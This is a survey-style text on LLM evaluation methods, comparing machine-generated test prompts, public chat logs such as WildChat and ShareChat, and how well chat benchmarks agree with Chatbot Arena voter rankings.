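A model's size is evidently a poor guide to how well it writes test prompts. The benchmark ranks 22 models, which makes 231 pairs. With Claude as the judge, prompts from the largest Qwen model put only five more pairs in the right order than prompts from a Qwen model with 1/24 as many parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, also a large model, did worse than the small Qwen model.

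Claude's prompts were clearly the best when Claude was also the judge, but Qwen2.5-72B's were slightly ahead with Llama as the judge and more clearly ahead when Qwen judged its own. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges may be better at keeping to the required output format on prompts from their own family. (Whether a generated test also favours the model that wrote it is a separate issue.)

The proportions come from the form, so changing the generator won't fix them. The program draws each value of a slot about equally often, so 27% of the English prompts have a "virtuoso" writer, and humorous prompts (7.4%) are twice as common as neutral ones (3.6%). The lists include consumer rights and software development as subtopics, but the program drew neither for the 500 English prompts. A tester could weight the lists to match real use, but would need a log of real conversations to find the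 weights. The program also can't draw anything that nobody thought to put on a list.

### Making prompts harder

The difficulty slot may have little effect. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for multiple-choice questions at ten levels of difficulty, then measured how often a group of models got them wrong. On one set of subjects, the correlation between requested and actual difficulty was only 0.021. When the model rated its finished questions instead, the correlation was 0.089. A stronger model might do better, but a tester can't be sure that "very hard" prompts are harder than "easy" ones without checking.

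It worked better to have the model take its own test. If $a$ is the answer in the key and $\bar{a}^{1}, \dots, \bar{a}^{T}$ are the model's answers on $T$ separate attempts, its estimate of the difficulty is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\bar{a}^{j} \neq a]$$

$\beta$ is the share of attempts that disagree with the key, so if four attempts out of ten disagree, $\beta$ is 0.4. The correlation with actual difficulty rose to 0.415. Yuan and colleagues' generator, BenchMaker, uses questions with high $\beta$ values as examples when prompting for harder ones.

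A question also gets a high $\beta$ if its key is wrong. BenchMaker guards against this in two ways. The model checks its work at each step while it writes the question, the explanation, the options and the answer. Then, if its most common answer on the repeated attempts conflicts with the key, it compares the reasoning behind both and picks one. At half a cent per question this is good value, but the same model writes the questions, answers them and resolves the conflicts, so neither check will catch a mistake that it makes consistently.

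### Searching for topics that meet stated goals

AutoBencher measures difficulty on a different model and uses the result to choose its next topics. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, begin by turning the aims of a benchmark into numbers. For tests of knowledge and skill there are four:

- **Salience** is a yes/no condition that the topic is important enough. For general knowledge, its Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views.
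- **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model.
- **Separability** is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. (Other benchmarks use the word differently.)
- **Novelty** is high when the models finish in an unexpected order. A regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new topic from its accuracy on older tests, and novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

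Among the salient topics, AutoBencher looks for the topic $c$ with the highest value of

$$J(c) = \text{Novelty} + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Difficulty} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Separability}$$

where the weights are $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 10$. Suppose three models score 90%, 60% and 30% on a topic. Difficulty is 0.1 and separability is 0.2. If older tests predicted exactly this order, novelty is 0 and the total is 2.1. If they predicted the reverse order, novelty is 2 and the total is 4.1, so AutoBencher prefers the topic that upsets the established ranking.

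The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each one that passes the salience condition. Another model answers the questions, and its accuracy on every topic is included in GPT-4's next prompt to steer the proposals towards that model's weak points. After the last round, AutoBencher calculates the full objective for every topic and writes a larger set of questions on the topic that scores best. A run costs about $15.

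Feedback between rounds makes AutoBencher's questions much harder. The best model's error rate was about 10% on the history questions in MMLU. On AutoBencher's history questions, it was 26% without feedback and 44% with it. The search also found topics on which some models ranked unexpectedly high or low. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests but fell to 16 on Fordism (Henry Ford's system of mass production), while OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from 8 to 2.

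AutoBencher guards against wrong answer keys by giving the model that writes the questions information that the models under test don't have. The question writer gets Wikipedia articles for history, economics and science. For mathematics, it writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer key. Crowdworkers found errors in about 5% of the questions, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to about 7% in history and science. A search for difficult topics will tend to select questions with wrong keys, because every model appears to fail them, but an error rate of 7% can't account for a failure rate of 44%.

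Some of the questions with correct answers are still poor. One published example asks "What major advantage did Fordism bring to industrial production?" The answer key gives a reduction in the manpower a factory needed, so a model that sensibly answers "cheaper cars" may be marked wrong. Article views show that people read about a topic, but they are weak evidence that anyone would ask this question. The search optimises only for the four goals its designers specified, and none of them rewards a prompt for resembling something a user would send.

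### Writing questions from documents

Other methods take their topics from a document. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, divide a text into its sections so that the questions are spread over the whole document. A model lists the topics in each section that would make good, difficult questions. For each topic, it writes a question, the answer and a justification. The justification is only meant to make the model less likely to write a wrong answer, and it doesn't appear in the test.

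Majurski and Matuszek compared model-written questions with human-written ones, using 12 existing datasets of questions that people had written about short passages. They had models write new questions about 100 passages from each dataset. The rankings from the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order.

A model had reworded nearly all the human questions so that they would make sense without the passage, which makes the comparison a little less clean. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the specific date of Super Bowl 50 at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. Even after this rewording, most of the generated questions were longer and more complicated than the human ones.

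A model that checked the answers against the passages gave the larger generators more than 9.5 out of 10 for correctness, and the smaller ones noticeably less. Human experts provide stronger evidence. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had several AI agents write problems from sources such as textbooks, using a graph of the solution to make the answers more reliable. The benchmarks cover machine learning and corporate and personal finance. Experts who reviewed them found a significantly lower rate of wrong answers than in MMLU or GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

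Documents are a good way to keep facts straight, and a company can use its own manuals, but they don't contain people's reasons for asking. A model that reads a guide to renting will ask what the maximum legal deposit is, while the tenant with the repainted flat wants to know whether the landlord can do *that*. Majurski and Matuszek print a question about the year in which French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg, "securing the seaward approaches to Quebec". That phrase is copied from the source passage, and anyone who could add it would probably have the answer in front of them.

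### Feedback on realism

A newer method searches for questions that cause failures but still sound natural. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR*, used it to test a shopping assistant that answers questions about products. An inner loop rewrites individual questions, for example by adding typos or changing the tone, and keeps those that get the worst answers. An outer loop rewrites the instructions that produce the questions, based on notes about what led to bad answers and what sounded unnatural. Each round, it writes three new versions of the instructions. One extends a successful strategy, one tries a contrasting strategy, and one targets kinds of failure that have rarely come up.

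In one case, the system began with a plain question about how many audio inputs a television had. The outer loop added a second part about whether a 3.5 mm cable would work. The inner loop turned this into "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant replied that the television had two audio inputs and ignored the connector.

The assistant gave unhelpful answers to about 56% of PQR's questions, compared with 46% for the best of four earlier methods and 32% for the weakest. Experts rated PQR's questions 2.50 out of 3 for realism, close to the 2.69 they gave real shoppers' questions. But the 56% is weak evidence of how often the assistant fails its customers, because PQR searches for failures and Lu and colleagues give no matching figure for the real questions. A judge model also decides which answers are unhelpful, so some of the failures PQR finds may be the judge's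 mistakes rather than the assistant's. In a check of 30 answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.75 with three experts' verdicts.

PQR's questions were as varied as the shoppers' by one measure, the average distance in meaning between questions (0.55 against 0.53). The test covered 100 products, which must have helped, because a question about diapers will differ from one about a sofa. Variety is harder to get when all the questions have the same purpose. *RealityTest* (2026) compares ways to find out whether a conversation partner is an AI. On a similar measure, its 100 machine-written queries, 80 of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average distance of 0.53, compared with 0.85 for human-written ones. None of 10,000 random samples of 100 human queries was as uniform as the machine-written set.

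In a mixed test set, real questions represent ordinary traffic, so generated prompts don't need to resemble it and can serve a narrower purpose. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a set that starts with real questions, collected from places where people ask them and changed as little as possible. Experts add prompts for rare situations, and a model fills the remaining gaps. The model also writes companion prompts for controlled comparisons, such as a second version of the deposit question with only the country changed. About 65% of the set stays the same between rounds of testing, and the rest changes as the subject does.

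## What chat logs and generated sets cover and leave out

Prompts from a chat log reflect the habits of that site's users, while generated prompts reflect whatever their designer thought to ask for. Researchers have now described enough of both kinds of data to compare them with everyday use of chat models.

### Three public logs

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat come from research sites where people knew that others might read what they typed. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead collects conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. The table compares the three logs. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

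| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, first release | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 | 142,808 |
| Languages | 65 | 68 | 95 |
| Share in English | 78% | 53% | 62% |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flags | 3.1% | 6.1% | 2.9% |

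The language counts are uncertain. The WildChat paper reports 65 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zheng and colleagues counted 154 in the same data with a different language detector.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 clusters. Most of the prompts fell into five clusters about coding and software. Three other clusters were about unsafe topics, and two contained many copies of the same template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk.

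Visitors who came to test and compare models often pasted in the same prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* found 6,403 messages that matched patterns for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), but only 2,199 distinct texts among them. The mix also depends on which model people chose to talk to. Even in opening messages, which people sent before the model had replied, the share flagged for harassment ranged from 0.2% to 7.0% across models. Testers should therefore remove duplicates and avoid drawing too many prompts from one model's visitors. They cannot limit the number of prompts per visitor, because the release has no user identifiers or timestamps (*RAW*, 2026).

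In *WildChat*, a classifier put 62% of a sample of 1,000 English conversations under "assisting or creative writing" and only 7% under coding. Most conversations are short. In a random sample of about 100,000 that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew for OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, about 67% had two user turns or fewer and 3% were only a greeting. At that rate, a random test of 500 prompts would include about 15 greetings.

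WildChat's site was free and required no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests this may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted explicit content. The data fit the last two guesses. Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, account for about a quarter of the first release, and 89% of the flagged user messages are sexual.

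ShareChat's users decided to share a conversation only after they had finished it. Yan and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. But letting users choose what to share also strongly skews the sample, because people will happily post a funny or impressive exchange but probably not one about a rash or an afternoon of failed debugging. The team also found the links through the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, which would rarely hold a link sent privately between friends.

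ShareChat covers five platforms very unevenly, with 72% of its conversations from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 from Claude. What people ask also varies by platform. Users sought information in 63% of messages on Perplexity, which answers with web sources, compared with 34% on ChatGPT. *Search Arena* (2025) likewise found that people ask for more up-to-the-minute information when a chatbot can search the web. The newer and larger sharetrawl collection also relies on share links, so its conversations are selected in much the same way.

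### Compared with everyday use

The best description of everyday use comes from OpenAI, which has access to its own traffic. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. About 77% of the conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10% of messages, and computer programming only 4.2%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year.

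*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applies the same categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and compares the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures.

| Share of use | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT consumer plans, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants a task done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| User wants information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
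| Topic: practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Topic: self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Some of this gap may be specific to Australia. In further WildChat samples, the share of work-related conversations varied by country, from 41% for the United Kingdom to 84% for China. Ma and colleagues also warn that the two datasets differ in period, users and classification procedures.

The self-expression figure looks especially doubtful. That topic, which includes greetings and role play, stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024 and then climbed to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues read the rise as people turning to ChatGPT for more personal conversation. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that the automated traffic late in WildChat's collection period includes many identical templates for jobs such as translation. Greetings in the Australian data also averaged barely more than one turn, which is odd for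 people seeking company. Ma and colleagues' reading could still be right, but researchers should remove the automated traffic before trusting it.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat, with the worst months left out, to Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat use and creative writing 21.6%, against 5.1% and 3.5% on Copilot. Travel was five times as common on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot is an imperfect basis for comparison because it belongs to a search engine and about half or more of its tasks were simple lookups. Still, both comparisons suggest that WildChat has too many requests to produce text, such as a letter to a landlord, and too few requests for information or advice, such as whether the landlord can keep a deposit.

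Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, got closer to everyday use by collecting people's existing chat histories. They paid 300 people to request their data under European data protection law and donate it. The resulting 138,000 conversations date from December 2022 to January 2026 and average 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat.

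That comparison is a little unfair, because donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and about 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues therefore also looked at 300 WildChat users who met the same conditions. These users averaged 2.6 turns, still less than half the donors' average. Frequent users evidently hold longer conversations in their own accounts than on a free research site. Nobody can turn the donated histories into a public benchmark, because the team has promised not to share them and to delete them within three years of finishing the project.

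### Missing people and missing work

Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common topics in the donated conversations. Public logs probably contain too little on both, since few people want to publish their symptoms or debts. WildChat does have plenty of sexual content, which is also sensitive. People seem more willing to type things they would hide from acquaintances when they are anonymous, but they avoid details that could identify them if their chats may be published.

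OpenAI's figures also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts, people who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, and deleted conversations, which may well be the most sensitive. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026 but still excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it likely understates business and technical use. The 4.2% for programming is therefore a fair guide to what people type into ChatGPT but not to how they use AI overall. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT use in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to other tools.

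The older logs are also out of date, because prompts from 2023 can't reflect two later changes in how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia, such as making or analysing images, reached 7.8% of messages after a new image model came out in April 2026. In almost every country, people over 35 also now send a larger share of messages than they did a year earlier.

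The largest gap is agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with software tools. Sheahan and Carroll note that WildChat has almost none of it. Several new logs do, all from programmers:

- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 user prompts from developers who had agreed to public logging. About 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code.
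- *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions from popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub displays these sessions openly, so the team didn't ask developers to opt in. Nearly all come from GitHub's own Copilot agent.
- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the totals can't simply be added up.

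Even within programming, these logs contain requests a tester might not expect. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). But all the logs cover public code, and the developers recorded in SWE-chat are early adopters. None of the public logs discussed here cover agents that book travel or sort a company's invoices.

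### What an attribute grid guarantees

A tester can fill such gaps with generated prompts and control the mix with an attribute grid, such as the form in Zero-shot Benchmarking. Because a program picks each value at random, the tester can calculate what the set is likely to contain. Suppose every slot has 20 equally likely values and the model writes 500 prompts. The chance that one particular combination of $k$ values never comes up is

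$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20^k}\right)^{500}$$

The chance that a set generated from the grid misses a single value, such as an angry tone, is practically zero. The chance that it misses a pair, such as an angry tone and the topic of renting, is 29%, and for three values it is 94%. The set will therefore almost certainly include angry writers and prompts about renting, but it may not include an angry tenant. A tester who cares about angry tenants can request them directly.

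Picking features at random also loses the connections between them. In the Australian WildChat conversations, 97% of requests for technical help were related to work, but only 5% of self-expression was. Picking topic and purpose separately, with work at its overall share of 61%, would make 39% of the technical requests unrelated to work instead of 3%. Unusual combinations can be useful in a stress test, but in a test of everyday performance they take the place of requests that people actually make.

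A designer can easily leave false premises off such a form. A tenant might write, "the law says landlords have to repaint every 2 years so how do i make him pay me back". If no such law exists, a good answer has to correct that mistake first. A designer who added a slot for false premises would have to guess how common they are.

Messages that depend on earlier context are equally easy to leave out. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user whose whole message is "10 more", which makes sense only after an earlier request for activities to do with teenagers. A method that produces single, self-contained prompts will never produce such a message. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* mentions that WildChat's prompts include ambiguous requests and switches between languages. Lone greetings such as "hi" are also easy to leave out, since few designers would set aside prompts for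 them.

Some requests only become unusual as the conversation goes on. Baumann and colleagues describe "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, and "mind changers", who switch goals partway through. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. A benchmark that gives complete instructions at the start leaves out both kinds of user.

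### Are model-written prompts less varied?

WildChat compares its chat log with several sets that people or models wrote specifically for a dataset, including the training data for Stanford's Alpaca, which a language model wrote. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of prompt length divided by the average, so that sets with long and short prompts are comparable.

| Set | Who wrote the prompts | Average length in tokens | Relative spread of length |
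|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 0.8 |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 2.4 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced volunteers | 33 | 2.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 70 | 2.1 |
| WildChat | Users | 296 | 5.4 |

The model's prompts vary much less in length than those in any of the human sets. The moderation tool flagged only 0.01% of the model's prompts as toxic. But it flagged none of the experts' prompts in Dolly, so people who write prompts for a dataset also tend to avoid toxic language.

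Length is a shallow measure, so the team also tested how well each set covers the others. They trained a copy of a small language model on each set's opening prompts, then measured how well it predicted the prompts in the other sets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT (another log of shared conversations) better than any copy except those trained on these sets. It also came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat's larger size may have helped. On a map of 10,000 prompts from each set, which removes that advantage, WildChat overlapped with the other sets and extended beyond them. But the map reduces very complicated data to two dimensions, and the team gave no figure for the difference in coverage.

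Alpaca dates from 2023 and was made for training that needed short, plain prompts. In newer work, PQR's product questions were as varied as real shoppers', but RealityTest's machine-written queries were much less varied than human ones.

Both results use the average distance in meaning between prompts, which is a weak measure of coverage. If a set has $k$ equally common topics, and prompts on the same topic are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the average distance is about $1 - 1/k$. Two topics give 0.5 and ten give 0.9, but a hundred give only 0.99, so a set can score well while leaving out most of what people ask about.

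### Handwritten sets by the same standard

Datasets that people wrote or collected also contain repetitive requests. Most of AlpacaEval's tasks come from such datasets, and Lin and colleagues counted more than 20 recipe requests in the benchmark, so at least 2.5% of it tests nearly the same skill. Repetition also makes the results look more certain than they are, because a model that writes bad recipes will lose on many of these tasks together.

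The complaint that AlpacaEval has too little coding and mathematics is weak if the standard is everyday use. AlpacaEval is 6% coding and 3% mathematics, close to Chatterji and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use, which are 4.2% for programming and 3% for mathematical calculation. Arena-Hard-Auto is much further from those figures, with 57% coding, although all its prompts come from real users. MT-Bench's equal categories give coding 12.5%, which is sensible for comparing skills but isn't based on how often people ask for help with coding.

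AlpacaEval covers long requests less well. WildBench's requests are about six times as long on average, and over 20% of its tasks include earlier turns, while AlpacaEval has only single messages. Some of the difference in length comes from WildBench's filter, which favours harder tasks. A tester could keep AlpacaEval's subject mix but replace most of its recipe requests with longer, messier requests from a log.

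## Agreement with rankings by human voters

Benchmark makers usually validate a chat benchmark by checking whether it ranks models in the same order as voters on Chatbot Arena, which has human comparisons of more models than any other public source. If a benchmark that costs $20 per model gives the same order as a million votes, a developer can rank a model without waiting for votes. Benchmark makers often also treat a close match as evidence that their prompts are good, which is a harder claim to support.

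### Measuring agreement

Suppose voters and a benchmark have both rated three invented models. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Arena rating | Benchmark win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 ± 8 | 60% ± 3 |
| B | 1290 ± 8 | 62% ± 3 |
| C | 1100 ± 8 | 25% ± 3 |

Models A and B score close together and C scores far behind, both with human voters and on the benchmark, but A is first with voters and B is first on the benchmark. Whether this counts as good agreement depends on how agreement is measured.

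| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of model pairs in the same order | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Kendall's τ | Share of pairs in the same order minus share in the opposite order | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | How closely the rank positions match | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the scores themselves follow a straight line | 0.996 |
| Separability | Share of pairs whose benchmark intervals don't overlap | 2 of 3, or 67% |
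| Agreement with confidence | Average over pairs: 1 if both sources separate the pair and agree, −1 if both separate it and disagree, 0 otherwise | 0.67 |

If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is simply (τ + 1)/2. Spearman's formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The Pearson correlation is almost perfect because C is so far behind that the mistake about A and B hardly matters. A developer choosing between A and B would learn nothing from it.

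The last two measures, separability and agreement with confidence, take uncertainty into account. If the benchmark's intervals were ± 20 points, all three intervals would overlap and both measures would fall to 0, while the correlations would stay the same.

### Arena-Hard against MT-Bench

Li and colleagues introduced these two measures in 2024 to compare Arena-Hard-Auto with older benchmarks. They used 20 models, from GPT-4-Turbo down to Llama-2-70B, and Arena's English ranking from April 2024.

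| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's τ | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |

Twenty models make 190 pairs. Arena-Hard ranked 171 of them in the same order as human voters did, and MT-Bench ranked 156, a fairly modest difference. But Arena-Hard separated 166 pairs with confidence, while MT-Bench had only enough data to separate 43.

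The number of prompts and the scoring method, rather than the use of human-written prompts, probably explain most of MT-Bench's low separability. MT-Bench collects 160 scores per model, while Arena-Hard collects 1,000 judgments, so MT-Bench should have wider confidence intervals. AlpacaEval, whose prompts come mostly from older datasets and were not filtered for difficulty, separated 158 model pairs, eight fewer than Arena-Hard.

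The published agreement figures also don't quite fit their definition. Voters separated only 85.8% of the pairs, and every other pair should score 0, so an average over all pairs can't exceed 85.8%, but one published figure is 90.9%. Li and colleagues may have averaged only over the pairs that voters separated.

The Spearman correlation also depends heavily on the judge. With the same 500 prompts, it was 93.2% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama-3-70B. A gap of a few points between two benchmarks that use different judging methods is therefore very weak evidence of a difference between their prompts.

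### Where the 98.6% comes from

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% with human preferences, well above the 93.2% in the table. They got the higher figure by comparing the judge's verdicts with human votes on hard English prompts only, after applying a correction called style control to both.

Style control adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

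$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here $z$ contains the differences in length and in the use of headers, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters or the judge give to each. The strengths $\beta$ then estimate which model would win if both wrote in the same style. Length differences are relative, so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520.

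Limiting the reference to hard prompts raises the correlation. Correcting only the votes for style lowers it somewhat, and correcting both the votes and the judge's verdicts gives the headline figure:

| Reference ranking | Style control | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All English votes | None | 93.2% |
| Votes on hard English prompts | None | 96.7% |
| Votes on hard English prompts | On the votes only | 94.9% |
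| Votes on hard English prompts | On both | 98.6% |

Comparing a test of hard prompts with votes on hard prompts is reasonable, and style control prevents a model from raising its score just by giving longer answers. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, and fell from 41.7 to 39.8 with it. But some people have good reasons to want a longer answer, and style control removes that preference too. The 93.2% figure is more relevant for a developer who wants to know how ordinary voters will rank a new model.

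### WildBench's six models

Lin and colleagues report even closer agreement for WildBench, with a Pearson correlation of 0.98 for its pairwise comparisons and 0.95 for its single-answer scores. They give 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. All these figures, which they repeated in the 2025 conference version, cover only the top six models.

Lin and colleagues focus on the top-ranked models because new models will mostly compete with the best existing ones. That makes sense, but with only six models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.99 by the standard approximation.

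On all 14 models with complete data, WildBench's pairwise comparisons still do best, at about 0.97. Its single-answer scores fall to 0.940, behind both versions of AlpacaEval (0.952 and 0.951). By Spearman correlation, they are also behind Arena-Hard (0.943 against 0.965). The advantage of the single-answer scores therefore depends on which models are included.

Rankings can also correlate highly and still disagree seriously about individual models. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, against 34.4% for Llama-3-70B, but WildBench ranked the larger model higher. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks, because the smaller model kept up with the larger one on creative and information-seeking requests but was weaker overall.

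### Selected prompts against random ones

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of prompts matters by keeping the judge and the source the same. They compared 250 WildChat prompts selected by their pipeline with 250 random WildChat prompts, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for both. They repeated the test with Arena prompts, comparing 500 selected prompts with two random samples of 500.

| Prompt set | Separability | Spearman correlation with voters |
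|---|---|---|
| WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, random | 75.6% | 45.5% |
| Arena, selected | 80.5% | 94.7% |
| Arena, random sample 1 | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Arena, random sample 2 | 76.3% | 72.5% |

The WildChat percentages are consistent with a comparison of ten models, so a few misplaced models could change the correlation substantially. Even so, selecting prompts clearly improved agreement with the human rankings in both logs.

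The reason is less clear, but most likely the judge and the voters apply different standards to answers to everyday prompts. On a hard coding problem, both will tend to favor the answer that works, whereas the choice between answers to "write something nice for my sister" depends on taste. Noise alone would make it hard for the benchmark to separate the models, but the random sets still separated about three quarters of the pairs, often in an order that voters didn't share. The random Arena prompts are also a better sample of what voters were asking than the selected ones are.

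Other evidence fits this explanation. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compares seven LLM judges with Arena voters and finds that all seven weigh length, bold text and creativity differently from people. The gap on length was smallest for GPT-4.1 and largest for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Random prompts might therefore match the voters' rankings much better with a judge whose preferences are closer to theirs. Li and colleagues' test shows that filtering improves a benchmark with the kind of judge they used, but it doesn't show that ordinary prompts are bad test inputs.

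### Generated prompts against Arena prompts

Pombal and colleagues made the closest comparison of two prompt sources. They ranked the same models once with 500 prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and once with Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers both times, on the same six-point scale. For Chinese, French and Korean, they used a version of Arena-Hard translated by Google Translate.

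In English, pairwise accuracy was 0.857 with the generated prompts and 0.905 with the Arena prompts. The table converts the published scores to numbers of pairs.

| Language | Models | Pairs | Right with generated prompts | Right with Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 231 | 198 | 209 |
| Chinese | 22 | 231 | 193 | 208 |
| French | 12 | 66 | 56 | 55 |
| Korean | 13 | 78 | 66 | 72 |

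Arena prompts did better in three of the four languages. In French, the generated prompts were ahead by a single pair (0.8485 against 0.8333), which is far too small a difference to show that they are better.

The English gap of 11 pairs is also less reliable than it looks, because one misplaced model can affect many pairs. Voters ranked Llama-3.1-70B second and the generated benchmark ranked it ninth, which accounts for 7 of the benchmark's 33 wrong pairs. In French, voters ranked Llama-3-70B fourth and the benchmark ranked it tenth, which accounts for 6 of the 10 wrong pairs. The judge's instructions may have contributed, since they require the lowest score for any answer in the wrong language.

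Still, a set of prompts that cost $5 came close to one selected from 200,000 real messages. It also did better than the usual knowledge and reasoning tests. Averaging the scores on a group of standard English benchmarks put 191 pairs in the right order, and GPQA alone managed 168. (GPQA's authors wanted to test difficult science, so predicting chat votes was never its purpose.)

Pombal and colleagues also tested translation, using rankings by professional translators at WMT24, an annual translation competition, instead of Arena's. The professionals had also produced the test texts. An LLM judge using generated texts ordered 113 of 143 pairs of systems as the professionals had. Four specialised scoring programs, run on the professionals' own texts, matched between 116 and 119. The scoring methods differed as well as the texts, but the comparison suggests that the result in chat wasn't a fluke.

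### The shared source

Pombal and colleagues call the Arena prompts an "upper bound" because the people who wrote them also cast the votes behind the reference ranking. The prompts and the votes therefore share topics, habits and gaps. If Arena's visitors ask too many coding questions, a benchmark made from their prompts will match their votes partly because it repeats the same imbalance. A generated set with a more sensible mix of topics could agree less with the ranking for that reason.

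Li and colleagues' tests suggest that this circularity explains only part of the agreement. The random Arena prompts matched the votes poorly even though they came from the same source. Agreement reached 91.5% with the selected WildChat prompts, which came from a different site, and 96.4% with Arena-Hard on ten models, possibly the same ten as in the WildChat test. The shared source may therefore account for a few percentage points, and careful selection seems to matter more.

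It is unclear why, in English, Arena prompts match the human ranking on 11 more pairs than generated prompts do. Arena prompts come from the same source as the human votes, are strictly selected, and are realistic, and any of these could be the reason. Running WildBench's tasks or the selected WildChat prompts through Pombal and colleagues' judging setup would help, because those prompts are also real and selected but come from outside Arena. If they also matched the human ranking on about 209 pairs, the shared source would be an unlikely explanation.

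### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Pombal and colleagues' English ranking ranges from a strong model with 72 billion parameters to one with 1 billion. Almost any sensible test will put these two in the right order. Closely ranked models are harder to order. According to the published ranks, the generated benchmark ordered only 15 of 28 pairs correctly among the eight models that voters ranked highest, which is about chance. Among the top ten, it ordered 32 of 45 correctly. Its overall accuracy of 86% depends heavily on pairs that few developers would need a benchmark to decide.

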